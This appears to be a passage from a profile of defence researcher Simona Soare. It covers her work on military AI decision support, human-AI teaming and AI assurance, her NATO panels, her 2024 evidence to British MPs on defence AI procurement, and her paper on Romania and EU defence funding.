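In her IISS work, Soare argues for AI-supported decisions because sensors collect far more data than people can examine. She argues that a force that sorts this data automatically should notice threats earlier and act sooner.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen made a more fundamental objection in a 2023 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They argue that machine learning works by induction, or generalising from past cases, whereas command requires abduction, or finding the best explanation for incomplete and perhaps misleading evidence. If an enemy column turns back, a system trained on earlier battles may classify the movement as a retreat because most such movements were retreats, while a good commander asks whether this enemy wants to be seen retreating. Hunter and Bowen think that more data and computing power cannot overcome this limitation.

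That last claim is hard to defend in 2026, now that AI systems form and test explanations in scientific research. The practical difficulty remains, because wars are few and differ from one another, and the enemy tries to deceive. *Software-defined Defence* similarly notes that China's armed forces have very little data on current wars and none on future ones.

Soare and her co-authors answer part of the objection. They want people to define the mission, and they call current AI brittle and in need of special testing. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that software will replace the general, but they say less about a general who stays in charge and sees only what the software has selected. The chapter on the US comes closest to addressing this. It warns that users treat a model's output as truth because nobody shows them how uncertain it is, and the remedy it reports is for the Pentagon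 and its suppliers to display that uncertainty. A confidence score, though, applies only to what the system has reported, and a commander also needs to know what it left out.

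## What does she work on at Lancaster University and with NATO?

Soare moved to Lancaster University after leaving the IISS. According to RUSI, she leads research there on AI safety and on human-AI teaming, which means dividing tasks between people and AI systems that work together. This is closely related to the question of how much a commander can safely leave to software. She seems to have published no findings on either topic. Her fullest public statement since the move is the evidence she gave to British MPs in February 2024, which is mostly about how the Ministry of Defence buys AI.

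### Senior lecturer or professor?

Soare told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee on 20 February 2024 that she had "recently joined" Lancaster, so she probably arrived in late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. The Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) lists her as a senior lecturer in strategy and technology.

She works in the department of Politics, Philosophy and Religion, belongs to the university's security research institute and supervises a doctoral student.

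Her current title is unclear. European Forum Alpbach's *Simona Soare*, a speaker page for a 2024 conference in Austria, calls her Professor of Strategy and Technology, as do ITEC and RUSI. But Lancaster's own page still listed her as Senior Lecturer in November 2025, as did CREST, a security research centre associated with the university, in May 2026. In Britain, a professor is normally two grades above a senior lecturer. Much of Europe uses "professor" more loosely, which might explain the Austrian page but not RUSI's, since RUSI is British.

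RUSI's page still gave her the higher title in July 2026, so she may have been promoted recently. But ITEC's nearly identical profile dates from 2025, when Lancaster listed her as a Senior Lecturer. Senior Lecturer is the safer title to use until Lancaster changes its page.

### The Lancaster projects

Lancaster lists three research projects under her name:

- **Countering Malicious Online Security Cultures (CYBER MALCULT)** runs from 1 February 2024 to 28 February 2027.
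- **NetworkPlus for Analytical Behavioural Science in Security and Defence (NABS+)** runs from 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2027. In British research funding, a "network plus" usually connects researchers and gives them small grants for pilot studies.
- **Dynamic Task Allocation in Human-AI Teaming (BLUE HAI)** ran from 6 January to 30 March 2025.

Her Lancaster pages don't include the projects' aims, partners or results, or her role in them. Only BLUE HAI's title refers to AI, and that project lasted twelve weeks. This is hard to reconcile with RUSI's statement that she leads "multi-year research" on AI safety and human-AI teaming. The longer projects may include such work, or she may have funding that the university doesn't list.

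### Human-AI teaming and AI assurance

Suppose a small team guards an airbase against drones. An AI system monitors the radar and cameras and flags anything suspicious, and an operator decides whether to jam it or shoot it down. The operator can check every alert on a quiet night, but not when forty drones arrive at once. The system might then start dismissing obvious birds by itself and pass on only the doubtful cases. When heavy rain makes the cameras unreliable, the operator goes back to checking every alert.

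Dynamic task allocation concerns when a task should pass between a person and a machine, and which of them decides. The handover is risky because an operator who has not been following the screen needs time to understand what it shows.

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system is reliable and safe enough for its intended use. At the airbase, testers would try the system in weather it had not met in training, and have a mock enemy try to fool it with decoys. They would also check that when it reports 90 per cent certainty, it is right about nine times in ten. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, from the British technology trade association techUK, recommends these kinds of tests because systems often do worse in real use than in controlled trials.

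Without good evidence, people may trust a system too much or too little. In *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, Trifiletti reports a warning from Christina Liaghati of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, that an officer who doesn't fully understand an AI tool may well go back to older methods. At the airbase, an operator might then check every alert by hand during an attack. Teaming therefore depends on assurance, because the operator needs to know how well the system does a job before handing that job over.

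### The NATO panels and the fellowships

Soare co-chairs two panels at NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, one on AI adoption and defence interoperability and the other on AI safety and assurance in defence. RUSI says she also co-chairs a lecture series on using AI to improve interoperability.

"Panel" is probably a loose description. *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), a list of new NATO activities from VTÚ, a Czech military research institute, names the seven main technical bodies of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which cover fields such as vehicles, sensors and information systems. None is specifically about AI, so Soare's panels are more likely working groups under one or more of them.

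Such work often begins with an exploratory team, which needs the support of at least two member countries and spends about a year deciding what to study. A research task group may follow, lasting about three years. NATO charges no participation fee, but VTÚ warns potential participants that it rarely covers their costs. Co-chairing therefore gives Soare some say over what allied researchers study, but probably no research budget.

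Two exploratory teams, both led by MITRE staff, started work in March 2023 on subjects very similar to hers. One worked on speeding up AI adoption and the other on making AI systems secure and trustworthy. According to Trifiletti, the adoption team was adapting a MITRE method whose first step is to check whether an organisation has the rules, data, staff and maintenance budget that AI needs. Soare made a similar point in her IISS report on digitalisation. Her panels may be successors to these teams, but Trifiletti does not mention her.

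Task groups usually produce a final report. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes one from January 2026, on balancing human decisions with increasingly autonomous machines. A lecture series brings specialists to an audience in a member country. The Armed Forces Academy's *The lecture series activity SET-336/RLS* describes two days of talks in Slovakia in June 2025 on AI and military situational awareness. Soare has no known connection with either the report or the lectures.

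No report from her panels appears to be public. VTÚ's list includes a lecture series, "Alliance Artificial Intelligence Readiness", due to start in March 2025. It sounds like hers, but it has a different title and no named chairs. NATO marked the series "unclassified", which is a separate category from "public release", so even work that contains no secrets may not be released outside the alliance.

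Soare is also a Senior Associate Fellow in Military Sciences at RUSI and a non-resident senior associate fellow at the NATO Defence College in Rome, which trains officers and officials from allied countries. CREST lists her subject at the college as defence innovation. Fellowships like these usually link outside experts to an institution without employing them.

### What she told MPs about British military AI

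The Defence Sub-Committee was examining whether the UK had the expertise to develop AI for its armed forces. Soare appeared before it with James Black of RAND Europe and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal who had led joint force development.

She considered funding one of Britain's strengths. Her team estimated that the UK was spending nearly £1 billion on defence AI, about twice as much as France or Germany. That is more than double the British figure in *Software-defined Defence* a year earlier, which covered only pledged research. The new estimate may cover all spending on AI, but she didn't explain the method to the MPs. She cautioned that much of the wider £4.5 billion digital budget paid for maintaining and upgrading old systems.

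She was more worried about the suppliers. The UK had fewer than 3,500 AI companies, mostly in the south of England, and 75 to 80 per cent of them were small firms or start-ups. She said only one start-up in five or six survived beyond four years, but gave no source. This seems low, since official statistics usually show about two in five new British businesses of all kinds surviving for five years.

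When Soare's team asked government agencies how they kept track of promising start-ups, they usually said they used an Excel spreadsheet. A company could be listed there for months before a suitable programme came up. Soare estimated that a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to survive, so a five-month wait could put it out of business.

She wanted the ministry to state clearly what problems it needed to solve, and to make more use of the partnerships that large arms companies were already forming with small firms. Relying on these partnerships would save officials from dealing with every start-up themselves. But it would also give the large companies more say over which ideas reach the armed forces, and in *Leading Edge* she had warned governments against relying too much on traditional suppliers.

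Soare also criticised the UK's 2022 defence AI strategy for having no clear measures of success. The only milestones she could find were bureaucratic, such as producing an implementation plan within a year, and the plan was not public. She would rather ask each military command how many real AI projects it was running and how close they were to use. This is a good test, although she didn't state what she was measuring in her own 2023 ranking of European forces either. She also thought that aiming for an "AI-ready" force within ten years would leave Britain far behind.

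She also complained that the ministry treats scale as a matter of buying a certain number of one system, when the harder task with AI is to spread compatible software across the army, navy and air force. In their summary of a 2025 workshop on NATO and technology, Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker report a similar conclusion about allied countries. Soare's discussion group, which also included Calcara, found too little planning for integration between nations. The workshop's rules prevent anyone from attributing the point to her.

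Her claims about China need more care. She told the MPs, apparently from memory, that a US study had found Chinese actors in about 80 per cent of the lower tiers of American defence supply chains. She used the word "infiltrated", which could mean anything from a Chinese owner to a single Chinese component, and a hostile government could exploit these to different effect.

Soare said nothing specific about AI safety. Black said safety is one reason armed forces can't "move fast and break things" as technology companies do, while Soare stressed that time wasted in procurement is military capability lost. The MPs asked mainly about money, skills and procurement, so this doesn't show that she thinks safety unimportant. The clearest public statement on the subject that carries her name is still the IISS report, which described current AI as brittle and in need of special testing.

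Reforms have since made British defence procurement faster, but they have not necessarily dealt with what is different about AI, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) from the American think tank CSIS. Officials still need specialist judgement to tell whether a system works as intended, and CSIS wants the UK to develop a market of trusted suppliers and assurance services. The problem of checking AI systems is closer to the subject of Soare's NATO panel than to most of what she told the MPs.

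### Romania and European defence money

Two weeks after the hearing, the French research institute IRIS published Soare's *Romania's Perception of the EU Defence Industrial « Toolbox »*, a paper on the EU defence programmes she had worked on in Brussels. She found that Romania had played only a modest part in EU defence projects. Other countries in Central and Eastern Europe had similar records, which suggested that the problem was regional as well as national.

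Romania bought most of its military equipment from the United States. It regarded those purchases as its own sovereign decision and feared that European talk of strategic autonomy could split NATO. Soare thought cooperation with European partners was nevertheless becoming more practical, and that EU programmes could help.

In a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, Favia (2025) cites this work as "Soare, 2024" for details of Romania's arms industry, such as the outdated technology and ageing workforce of the state-owned manufacturer ROMARM. The company could make 155mm artillery shells, but no Romanian firm could produce the gunpowder for them.

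Favia also cites Soare's paper when calling SAFE, an EU defence loan scheme, a test of Romania's ability to reform. That judgement is Favia's own, because the EU launched SAFE more than a year after the paper came out.

The scheme does bear on her argument, however, because it gives Romania a strong financial reason to buy less from the United States. In September 2025 it allocated the country €16.68 billion, on condition that no more than 35 per cent of the cost of components comes from outside the EU and its close economic partners. The German arms company Rheinmetall has also announced a €535 million powder factory in Romania, which could fill the gap in ammunition production that Soare identified.
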